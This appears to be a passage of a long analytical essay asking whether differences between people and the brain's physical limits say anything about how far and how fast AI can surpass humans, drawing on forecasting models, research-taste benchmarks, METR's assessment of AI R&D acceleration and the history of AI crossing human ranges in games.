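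A reader could also easily count the same evidence several times. Shockley's scientists, the Putnam scores and the programmers all show the same thing, that people vary widely. Anyone who updated on each as if it were independent evidence would end up at 63% instead of 54%.

Evidence about why people differ in intelligence would be more informative than further evidence that they do. AI Impacts gives two examples. If human intelligence were rising quickly because of new features in the brain's architecture, such features would presumably not be hard to discover. The other example is a finding that the best mathematicians share some unusual arrangement of the brain, with no drawbacks. If that finding were four times as likely when gains are easy as when they are not, it would raise the probability of easy gains from 54% to about 83%. So far geneticists have found thousands of tiny effects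 and nothing like this. The ancient DNA evidence of recent selection comes from changes in how common existing variants were, which needn't involve any new architecture.

The other example is resources: if brains that spend more energy on thinking were much smarter, that would suggest that intelligence improves easily with scale. The sibling comparison supports this only weakly, since a brain about 10% larger is associated with less than 3 extra IQ points. But AI developers can increase computation a thousandfold, and a 10% difference is a poor guide to the effect of such a large increase.

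The estimate would fall from 54% to about 37% if the differences turned out to be almost entirely damage, and if that result was half as likely in a world of easy gains as in one without them. One sign of damage on that scale would be a ceiling, with the people who carry the fewest faults all performing about equally well. Scientific output shows no such ceiling, and 80,000 Hours notes that the top 1% of scientists differ from one another more than scientists in general do. But luck and advantages that multiply would produce the same pattern even if the top scientists were nearly equal in ability.

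AI developers could get a more direct answer from their own systems. They could train a thousand copies of a small model, each with one random change to its settings or structure, and see how performance varied. If the scores ranged widely but no copy reliably beat the original, the result would resemble Barnett's widget machines, and the wide range wouldn't help them build a better model. If even 5% of the changes produced a reliable improvement, they could combine those changes and repeat the experiment to learn how soon the improvements ran out.

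## Whether a limit on brains would be a limit on machines

Differences between people are a poor guide to how easily AI will improve. The argument from optimality is based instead on the very long time that natural selection has had to work on brains. If the argument is right, it will be hard to build machines that go far beyond them.

### The argument step by step

The first premise is that intelligence helped our ancestors so much that selection kept raising it. The second is that selection stopped only when the harms of a little more intelligence outweighed the benefits, so returns to intelligence must already be falling steeply at the human level. The third is that the same falling returns apply to machines, because they have to solve the same problems under the same laws of physics. If all three are true, AI progress should slow soon after AI surpasses people, and each further gain should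 need far more computation than the last.

But selection can stop because the drawbacks are large rather than because the benefit is small. A forager's child might not have been able to spare a few dozen extra kilocalories a day, but the same amount of energy as electricity would cost a company less than a penny. So even if the second premise is true of foragers, we can't infer anything from it about returns for machines.

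Some people who debate AI forecasts online expect returns to drop off just above the human level for a more general reason. Each time a thinker halves its error rate, its accuracy rises by less, going from 50% to 75%, then to 87.5%, then to 93.75%. Others reply that small gains in accuracy matter a great deal in long tasks. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time can take about 10 steps before the chance of a mistake exceeds 10%. At 99.9%, they can take about 105. Returns diminish when measured by accuracy but not when measured by task length, and neither measure gives a reason to expect a drop-off just above the human level.

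### Which of the brain's limits a machine shares

The third premise depends on what limited the brain. Most of the figures for the brain below come from *Brain Efficiency*, an earlier essay by Cannell, and from Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). The estimates of experience come from *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

| Limit | Human brain | Machine |
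|---|---|---|
| Power | 10 to 20 watts | A billion watts in a very large data centre |
| Size | About 1.3 litres, after passing through a birth canal | Whole buildings |
| Signal speed | Up to 100 metres a second | About 150 million metres a second |
| Switching rate | Up to about 1,000 times a second | About a billion times a second |
| Wiring | Takes up most of the brain | Takes up most of a chip |
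| Inherited information | At most 0.8 gigabytes, for synapses that could hold 50,000 | Every connection, if the developer copies a trained network |
| Experience | About 200 million words by adulthood | Tens of trillions of words or more |
| Passing on a skill | Years of teaching for each person | An exact copy |

The limits on power and size come from the human body. Another animal, the long-finned pilot whale, has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, compared with about 20 billion in ours. But whales don't do mathematics, so size alone won't make a machine highly intelligent.

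Slow signals limit a brain's size too. At 100 metres a second, a signal takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. In that time, a signal in a wire could travel 225 kilometres, so a machine that worked at the brain's pace could be that wide. Cannell argues that brains are slow because speed takes energy. Running a brain a million times faster would take about 10 megawatts, and inside a skull it would get hotter than the surface of the sun. A data centre can supply 10 megawatts, but it has to spread the hardware out to cool it.

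Wiring limits machines too, sometimes more than it limits brains. A synapse both stores and uses a connection's strength, while an ordinary AI chip has to fetch most of its network's connection strengths from separate memory. Cannell estimates that reading every connection strength in a brain-sized network once would take almost 3,000 joules. Doing so 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts, or 30,000 times the power of the brain. Developers reduce the energy used per user by serving many users with each reading, but they can't eliminate it.

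The last three rows of the table may matter most. The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, so it can only supply a plan for growing a brain that learns. Everyone therefore has to learn algebra from scratch, and anything they work out but don't pass on is lost when they die. An artificial network with 5 trillion connections, stored at two bytes each, takes up 10 terabytes. A link carrying 100 gigabits a second could copy the network and everything it had learned in about 13 minutes.

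### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister point out that people type and memorise information far more slowly than their senses gather it. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information, the amount in the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded took about 5.5 seconds to memorise one. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so picking out one takes about 65 bits, and the champion memorised about 12 bits a second. The senses gather about a billion bits a second.

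*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove per second. The rate leaves out whatever doesn't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection from the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski that it also leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which they think carries most of a person's information. But Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Even for those tasks, 10 bits a second is a rough figure, since Zheng and Meister's table lists 39 for speech and up to 45 for reading.

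They suggest that the limit may date back to the first brains, which steered small sea creatures towards food. A body can only go one way at a time, so these brains didn't need to follow several routes at once. People still follow one train of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. A computer can examine thousands of positions in parallel, so this limit seems to be an accident of how our brains evolved.

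Still, removing this limit would make a machine faster without necessarily making it better at thinking. A program that copies out a manuscript at 200 words a second is a hundred times faster than the typist, but it could do this without understanding any of the text. A mathematician may spend years working out an idea that takes only a few hundred bits to write down.

### How close the brain is to physical limits

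Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, the Landauer limit, which is about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature. Cannell argues that a reliable computer needs closer to 1 electronvolt, and the same again for every nanometre it sends the bit along a wire. By this estimate, the brain's wiring would need up to about 1 watt and its synapses between 0.1 and 1 watt. A brain that runs on 10 watts would then be within a factor of ten or so of the best possible for its size.

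Cannell therefore forecasts that AI is unlikely to pull far ahead of the brain soon after matching it. If the brain is already near the limit of energy efficiency, chips will have made most of their possible gains by the time they match it. By contrast, if the brain wasted all but a millionth of its energy, engineers could still improve hardware a millionfold after matching it.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that these are limits of engineering rather than of physics. A computer can in principle recover most of the energy it uses to keep a bit reliable. Moving a bit also takes no minimum amount of energy. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Cannell allows about 6,000 electronvolts for one multiplication done the way a synapse does it, but the Landauer limit for a digital version is below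 0.32 electronvolts.

Cannell answered that the claim had only ever been about conventional computers, the kind people know how to build, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently. Almost nobody was working on machines that recover their energy. Limiting the claim to conventional computers narrows the disagreement a good deal, because the brain could be close to the best that anyone can do with conventional parts and still be thousands of times worse than physics allows.

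Two physicists whom the grant-maker Open Philanthropy consulted also thought the brain was far from the Landauer limit. Jess Riedel considers it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the limit, and mentions cells that use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020). David Wolpert notes that a neuron needs very complicated machinery to send a single bit down its fibre (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020).

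In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith used several methods to estimate how much computation it would take to do what a brain does. One method multiplies the number of signals that pass through synapses each second by the number of operations needed to imitate each signal. For example, 10¹⁴ synapses that each pass one signal a second, at 10 operations a signal, would need 10¹⁵ operations a second. Carlsmith found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible, thought 10¹⁵ more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

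A single chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 could do 10¹⁴ operations a second. But Carlsmith's figures apply only if the right software already exists and the machine has enough memory and fast access to it. They also cover only the computation needed to run such a system, and training it takes far more.

None of these estimates limits what a machine can do, because total computation is efficiency multiplied by power. A machine running on twenty megawatts uses a million times the power of a brain. Even if no machine could get more computation from a joule than a brain does, and this machine got only a hundredth as much, it would still do the computation of 10,000 brains. Cannell's own estimate is that if engineers knew how the brain works, ordinary chips could run a brain-sized mind on about a kilowatt. A billion-watt data centre could then run a million such minds.

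A million minds are not equivalent to one mind a million times better. In 1999, for example, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. But a developer can also use the computing power to run one much larger network, or to run a network for longer on each problem. If each tenfold increase in computation added the same amount of ability, a millionfold increase would add six times that amount.

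One of Cannell's critics also argued that people can just make more chips. Cannell replied in 2023 that this takes time and money, and that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, did not yet produce a million of its best ones a year. This is a reasonable argument about how fast AI can pull ahead of humans, but it doesn't imply that AI has to stop near the human level.

### Learning from few examples

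The best case for the brain's design is how little data it needs. By Patel's count, a person takes in 200 million words by adulthood, while a leading language model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) puts a 13-year-old at about 100 million words and Meta's Llama 3 at about 15 trillion tokens. The paper calls this a gap of three to four orders of magnitude, but its own figures give a ratio of 150,000 to 1, which is more than five orders of magnitude. Patel adds that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times as much data, even if the teenager's whole life up to then counts as training.

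One objection is that evolution did most of the learning in advance. Patel answers that the genome is much too small to hold the terabytes of a trained model, so evolution probably supplied good rules for learning rather than the results of learning. Another objection is that children also learn from everything they see and hear. But people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else, so the extra data can't be essential.

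The brain is also bigger than today's networks, with around 100 trillion synapses against Patel's rough guess of 5 trillion connections in a leading model, and larger networks need less data. DeepMind's Chinchilla study gives an idea of how much less. It found that a language model's error follows roughly

error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where N is the number of connections, D is the amount of text, and E, A and B are constants. Computation is proportional to N × D. When a developer has divided it in the best way, making the network 1% bigger and the text 1% shorter changes nothing, so 0.34 times the size term must equal 0.28 times the data term. The size term is therefore 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large network would remove the size term, and the data term could then grow 1.82 times without making the error any worse. This would reduce the text needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28),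 or about 8.5. Patel rounds it to 10. Either way it falls far short of 150,000, so people must be learning in some better way, and not just with a bigger network.

The comparison is still somewhat unfair to machines, because people rarely start a new task from nothing. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues changed a simple video game so that its objects no longer looked like ladders, keys or monsters. The time people took to finish it rose from less than 2 minutes to more than 20. Most of the changes hardly affected an AI program that had never learned what a ladder looks like. Some programs also learn from little real play by practising on simulated moves. Cannell cites EfficientZero, which reached human level on Atari games after two hours of real play and a huge number of simulated moves.

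Tests with unfamiliar games allow a fairer comparison between people and machines. *Language and Experience* (2025) tested people and programs on ten new games, with ten lives in each. The median person solved nine. A standard game-learning program solved no levels, and agents based on language models never got past one level in any game. But the researchers' own program, which tries to infer each game's rules, solved all ten games. A machine can therefore learn as fast as people do, at least in small games with clear rules.

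By October 2026 the gap was smaller. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tested newer agents against 21 to 30 college students in each game, and the best student still outscored every agent. After a disappointing round, the top three students set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. The agents tended to repeat what had worked before. They did better than the students when a game needed long sequences of actions or exact calculation. The best of 25 students is well above the average person, so these results don't show that most people still learn faster than AI. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which recorded people thinking aloud as they worked out new games, describes language-model agents as "rapidly closing the gap".

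Where people still learn from less data than AI does, this gives only limited support to the argument from optimality. It suggests that the brain's way of learning is very good, as you'd expect after a long period of selection. But it also proves that a 1.4-kilogram brain can learn a language from 100 million words, so AI has a lot of room to improve before it matches the brain. The gap would suggest a limit on machines only if there were some reason they couldn't learn the same way, and nobody has found one.

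Until somebody closes the gap, it will hold AI back most where data is scarce. In common kinds of work, copying the trained model makes up for it. If training a model costs a million times as much as teaching one person, but ten million copies then use the skill, each copy's share is a tenth of the cost of teaching a person. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) agrees that AI still needs more data than people do, and predicts that this will slow progress. But it argues that AI working inside a data centre could discover a better way of learning, which would carry over to other kinds of work, much as a brain that evolved for hunting can also learn string theory.

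### Could a machine only be faster?

Some people think machines can't surpass human thinking in any deep sense, because human thinking is already universal. The physicist David Deutsch is the best-known defender of this view. Chimpanzees could never build a rocket, however long they had, but on this view a person could come to understand anything with enough time. A superintelligent machine would then differ from us only as a fast computer differs from a slow one. Any general-purpose computer can run any other's programs if it has enough time and memory.

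This may well be true, but "enough time" can be very long. In principle, a person with a pencil and enough paper could do a language model's calculations by hand. If the network had 5 trillion connections, each requiring one multiplication, and the person did one multiplication a second, the first word would take about 158,000 years, so being universal in this sense doesn't mean a person could finish even one sentence in practice.

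If everyone can eventually understand any proof, then the student who gives up on number theory and the professor who teaches it differ only in speed, memory and patience. Those differences are still enough to determine which of them proves theorems. A machine whose only advantages were speed and memory could be as far ahead of the professor as the professor is ahead of the student, or much further.

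Defenders of universality usually have all of civilisation in mind rather than one person, and civilisation has libraries, specialists, computers and centuries to work with. If people may use any machine they can build, then whatever AI solves counts as something that people can solve, and the claim is true by definition. Without such machines, people can take centuries to solve a problem. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, a claim about whole numbers from about 1637. People may one day understand whatever a machine proves, as Deutsch's view implies, but that doesn't limit how far ahead of them the machines could be by then.

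## How forecasters turn human differences into estimates of AI progress

How soon AI far surpasses humans depends partly on how much research speeds up when the researchers are smarter. AI companies already use AI to help build the next AI, so each gain in ability could speed up the next one. Nobody can observe what a researcher far more capable than any human would contribute, so some forecasters estimate how much better the best human researchers are than typical ones and extrapolate.

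The forecasters use human differences only to estimate how much a gain in ability is worth, and rely mainly on past AI progress to estimate how hard it is to achieve. They don't argue that AI must be easy to improve because people vary so much, so Grace's point that a slow car may be broken matters less. Even if a lab's typical researchers are slower than its best because they carry more harmful mutations, replacing them with researchers as good as the best would speed up the lab just as much.

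### Research taste in standard deviations

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses differences between people as an explicit input. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues built it to forecast when AI will take over AI research and how fast progress will be after that.

In the model, AI first takes over all of a company's coding. Progress then depends mainly on research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Even with unlimited free coding, the company's supply of chips limits how many experiments it can run. If it can run only 100 a month, it has to choose better ones to learn faster.

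To place an AI on the human scale, the forecasters imagine an unlimited number of researchers like those at the company and ask what share of them the AI would beat. They convert that rank into standard deviations (SDs) on a bell curve, much as test makers do for IQ. An AI that beats all but one researcher in 740 is 3 SDs above the median.

These forecasters define superintelligence by how far an AI is ahead of top humans. A "superintelligent AI researcher" is ahead of the company's top human researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median one. If the top researcher is 3 standard deviations (SDs) above the median, the AI has to be 3 + 2 × 3 = 9 SDs above it. A full superintelligence has to meet the same standard at virtually every cognitive task, with the median professional as the baseline.

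The forecasters originally guessed that the top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. If every SD multiplies the value by the same factor, that factor is about 1.55, and

value at 9 SDs = 3.7^(9/3) = 3.7³ ≈ 50.

Such an AI would learn as much from 100 experiments as a median researcher learns from about 5,000.

The model also puts an upper limit on taste, so each further SD adds less as an AI approaches it. A simple formula, which is not the forecasters' own, shows why data on humans can't reveal where the limit is. Let g = 3.7^(x/3), where x is the number of SDs above the median, and let

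value = g ÷ (1 + g/100),

which can never exceed 100. The top researcher is then 3.6 times as good as the median one instead of 3.7 times, a difference that no survey could detect. But at 9 SDs the advantage drops from about 51 times to 34.

### Counting a better researcher as several ordinary ones

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, instead convert gains in ability into headcount. They take evidence of how much a slightly more capable researcher speeds up work today, and estimate how many extra researchers of the original ability would produce the same speedup. They then assume the same conversion applies to later gains in ability.

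Davidson has illustrated this with round numbers. Suppose that raising everyone's ability by 1 SD is equivalent to having three times as many researchers, and that this makes research 1.5 times as fast. (Three times the staff don't make it three times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and compete for the same chips.)

| Gain in ability | Equivalent number of researchers | Pace of research |
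|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 SDs | 27 times | 3.4 times |
| 6 SDs | 729 times | 11 times |
| 9 SDs | 19,683 times | 38 times |

One objection is that no number of average physicists would have matched Einstein. Davidson agrees that the last rows don't describe real crowds realistically. The method treats a gain in quality as extra people, which understates what a genius can do, but it also assumes that adding people always helps, which overstates what a crowd can do. Davidson hopes the two errors roughly cancel.

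They cancel exactly if every SD multiplies the pace by 1.5. The 19,683 researchers then drop out of the calculation, leaving only the assumption about SDs. The AI Futures Model makes nearly the same assumption, which may be why it gives such a similar answer at 9 SDs, although it measures the value of an experiment rather than the pace of research. AI Futures Project considers headcount a much less natural unit than taste, but changing the unit doesn't make the extrapolation any more reliable.

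### What ten times the computation buys

To turn SDs into a forecast about AI, the forecasters also need to know how much more effective compute it takes to gain one SD. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A company can raise it tenfold by using ten times as many chips for training, or by finding a method that gets the same result with a tenth of the computation.

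Davidson's settings implied that AI researchers trained with ten times the effective compute would make research 4 times as fast. Davidson checked this figure against a survey that asked researchers at AI companies how much faster a lab would go with better staff, and a 2025 estimate of how much effective compute separates a weaker human expert from a stronger one, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI-safety group Redwood Research. Together, these sources implied that research would be only about 2.2 times as fast.

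The survey figure in that calculation was 6.25, for a lab of only top researchers compared with one of only median researchers. Since 2.2 is about 6.25^0.43, Greenblatt's estimate implies that ten times the effective compute takes an AI 43% of the way from a median researcher to a top one, or 1.3 SDs if the top researcher is 3 SDs above the median. Covering the whole distance would take roughly 200 times the compute. Greenblatt assumed that developers would use part of the gain to run more copies or make them think faster, so a developer who used it all for ability could get more than 1.3 SDs.

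With a thousand times the effective compute, research would go 4³ = 64 times as fast using the higher figure, but only 2.2³ ≈ 11 times as fast using the lower one. Davidson concluded that the original settings might give too much weight to ability, but also had a reason to distrust the lower figure. It implies that doubling the compute behind each AI researcher would speed up research less than running twice as many copies of the existing one (1.27 times as fast versus 1.29, in the round numbers above). Companies would then have surprisingly little reason to train better models.

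### What the surveys can support

Davidson's first attempt at the check gave 1.5 instead of 2.2 because it used the wrong one of two survey figures. Replacing everyone at a real lab with researchers as good as its top ones would make it 2.5 times as fast, while doing the same at an imaginary lab staffed entirely by median researchers would make it 6.25 times as fast. The first figure is smaller because a real lab already employs its top researchers. The second is the right one for an AI that improves from median to top level. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the error would have reduced the predicted speed-up from about 11 times to 3.4 times.

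Another survey, with 12 respondents, provides some evidence on whether each SD is worth the same. The forecasters used the answers to compare the gain per SD from the 90th percentile to the top with the gain per SD from the median to the top. The two were nearly equal, with a typical ratio of 1.01 if the respondents had 1,000 researchers in mind and 0.95 if they had 100. This fits the assumption that each SD is worth the same, but the evidence is only 12 people's judgments about their colleagues.

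Nobody has experience with the other two-thirds of the distance, from 3 SDs to 9. On a bell curve, only about one person in 9 billion billion is above 9 SDs, and far fewer people than that have ever lived. The ranks don't measure how much better such a person would be at choosing experiments, for the same reason that an IQ score doesn't measure an amount of intelligence.

The size of an SD also depends on the group it is measured in. AI companies choose their staff carefully, so the staff differ from one another less than people in general do. If a company hired only people more than 2 SDs above the general average in some ability, the SD among its staff would be about a third of the SD in the population. A gain of 1.5 times per staff SD would then be a gain of 1.5 times for every 5 IQ-type points rather than every 15. Combining the staff figure with SDs from IQ tests would therefore underestimate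 the value of intelligence. The AI Futures Model partly deals with this in its definition of superintelligence, where the "median professional" is the median of everyone who took the SAT, if all of them had trained for the job.

The model may also underrate the best researchers, because it averages taste over a company's staff. If 0.3% of the staff have 3.7 times the usual taste, they supply only about 1% of the total, even though they often choose the direction for everyone else. The forecasters accept this criticism and say a more faithful version would be complicated to build.

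The other objection is that researchers today compete for ideas. A very good researcher works alongside others who are nearly as good and would soon have found many of the same ideas. An AI smarter than anyone before it would have no competition for ideas that were easy for it but almost impossible for everybody else. Davidson thinks this would probably raise the estimate. One could test this by comparing the very best researcher's contribution with that of the tenth best, rather than the median.

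### Changing one number

In the most extreme outcome of the AI Futures Model, research keeps getting faster through better taste alone, with no extra chips and no further improvement in coding. Each doubling of the speed-up from AI then takes less time than the one before. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity. It happens if taste improves quickly enough to outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Their median settings in December 2025 gave

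length of each doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.21,

where 0.315 represents how fast ideas get harder to find and 0.248 how fast taste improves. Each doubling would take about 20% longer than the last, so the process would slow down. But in 38% of simulations, which drew the inputs at random from the forecasters' ranges, the doublings got faster.

The value of human differences enters through the 0.248. If an AI climbs the human scale at a fixed rate, this number is proportional to the logarithm of the top researcher's advantage over the median. Changing only that advantage gives these results:

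| Value of a top researcher's experiments, compared with a median researcher's | Value at 9 SDs, with no upper limit | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 16 times | 1.76 |
| 3.7 times | 51 times | 1.21 |
| 5.3 times | 149 times | 1.00 |
| 6.25 times | 244 times | 0.94 |

The forecast changes from a slowdown to an explosion if the best researchers are more than about 5.3 times as good as typical ones, rather than 3.7 times. A dozen people's guesses can't separate those two figures. The forecasters have since revised their inputs. Lifland moved from 3.7 to 4, and Brendan Halstead chose 4.35. Even these small changes raise the value at 9 SDs from 51 to 64 and 82, respectively.

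Most of the movement in the forecasters' dates has had causes other than human variation. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because AI had improved at long programming tasks faster than they expected. Human variation matters more to the model's predictions about what happens after coding is fully automated.

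### Testing taste directly

Researchers have begun to replace the surveys with tests. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how much computation a model needs to match a human expert. It uses eight AI research problems, such as choosing the best training text for a small language model. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI writes all the code, so coding skill shouldn't affect the score. At least two of the 24 human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours on one chip to reach a score and the model needed 20 to match it, the model's multiplier is 2.

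The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. On the scale where 3 SDs correspond to a multiplier of 3.7, that would put it about 1.9 SDs above the experts. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, ignoring how long they took, doubled every 14.6 months and showed no clear acceleration. The models seem to have become much quicker at reaching a good answer, while the quality of the answers improved at the old pace.

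Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's settings. They reduced one input, the gain in general capability needed to double taste, to a little over half its original value. The probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast. It assumes that the fast trend continues and that the parts of taste they didn't test, such as choosing which problems are worth solving, improve just as quickly.

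The tasks were also unusually well defined, with a reliable score after every experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The strongest human experts also measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that variation, which the model Fable 5.1 rarely did. But the best model cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts, so it might do better with an equal budget. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in the 540 AI submissions they classified or in any of the humans' submissions, so forty hours on one chip may not be enough to show whether a person or model can invent something.

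Models are worse at judging which research is worth doing. An early test, TastyBench, asked models from late 2025 to predict which of 38 papers would gain citations fastest, and all the models did badly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested newer models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI-safety research. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with an experienced researcher's choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other researchers agreed with that choice 77% of the time.

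The human figure needs careful interpretation, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals for which a researcher was confident and saw a large difference in quality. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. This is a problem for a survey that asks how much better the best researchers' choices are, because experts who can't agree on which project is better may not agree on which colleagues choose well either. TasteVal avoids this problem by scoring what the experiments achieved, but it can do so only because someone else has already chosen the question.

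*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that human researchers went on to publish, and found that the AI fell well short of the human community's taste. The test is based on matching what people chose, so a good idea that everyone had missed would score badly. But studies of finished designs found a similar weakness. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to come up with better questions. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, AI agents that ran their own studies for 12 weeks were more rigorous than human researchers, but only 20% of their papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of human papers.

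So AI may already be better than good human researchers at one part of taste and worse at another, but the AI Futures Model represents both with a single number of standard deviations. People who are good at designing experiments may usually be good at choosing questions too, but the same needn't be true of AI. If AI improves more slowly at choosing questions, the 88% is too high.

### The pace inside Anthropic

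Forecasts of this kind also imply that AI should already be speeding up research to some extent. The best evidence on this comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees.

METR's staff concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure for all developers together was 1.4. METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.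 If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model reported a much larger effect on their own work. They said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The two figures are closer than they look. If 12 times the productivity works like 12 times as many researchers, then by Davidson's round numbers the pace would be about 2.5 times as fast, since tripling the researchers multiplies the pace by 1.5 and 12 is a little more than two triplings.

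The match could easily be a coincidence. The 12 comes from informal polls about a new model, while the benchmark scores cover a whole year. In a review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) gave the staff's answers little weight, partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning behind the newer assessment, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

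Even so, the result surprised some forecasters. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The surprise is a reason to expect somewhat more from AI researchers than the cautious estimates did. It is weak evidence about the value of taste at 9 SDs, because much of today's help is with coding and running experiments. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

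## How quickly AI has passed through the human range

The argument from variation predicts that AI will cross the human range almost at once. As Grace puts it, AI would not "spend years being employable but cognitively limited". AI has now passed the best humans at several tasks, so we can check the prediction.

### Games and photographs

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has estimated how long AI took to cross the human range in a handful of tasks.

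| Task | Weak human level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a beginner's rating | 2006: a higher rating than any human's | 49 |
| Draughts | About 1956: beats novices | 1994: draws six games with the world champion | About 38 |
| Go | By 1987: beats beginners | 2017: beats the top-ranked player | More than 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | 1998: beats someone who has just learned it | 2018: beats a strong professional | 20 to 21 |
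| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | 2012: beats the median of five untrained people | 2015: beats the better of two trained people | 3 |

Chess has the best measurements, because players have ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts an early program at about 800 points in 1957. The program Rybka reached 2902 in 2006, above the highest human rating ever, 2882. Programs gained about 43 points a year over that period, enough for each year's best program to score about 56% against the previous year's. From 2006 to 2020 they gained about 47 points a year, so they improved at about the same pace within the human range as beyond it. However, the 1957 figure comes from a graph with no stated source, and later programs earned their ratings mostly against other programs.

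Practice accounts for much of the gap between a beginner and a champion, but the argument from variation is about differences between brains. A generous assumption is that anyone could reach 2200 points, a professional's level, with enough practice. Programs improving by 43 points a year would still take about 16 years to get from there to the highest human rating.

The start and end points for the other games are rougher. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about how well early programs played. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, the program Chinook won its 1994 match only because the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew with cancer after six draws. Korzekwa (2020) bases the beginner date for StarCraft on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, and the professional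 in the table came about 13th in that year's championship circuit.

AI can take a long time to cross the whole human range and still cross part of it very quickly. According to Slate Star Codex, no Go program had beaten a professional in an even game by September 2015, but six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion. Anyone who looked only at professional players would have concluded that the human range was tiny.

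ImageNet looks like the exception mainly because the range of human scores on it is so narrow. People get five guesses at what a photograph shows. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the untrained people were right 81% of the time and the better trained person about 95%. That person had practised on only a few hundred images, far less training than a chess champion has. Scores also depend partly on knowing the names of dog breeds. Karlsson, in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, cites a later study with corrected labels, in which people recognised 99% of ordinary objects and the best model 95%.

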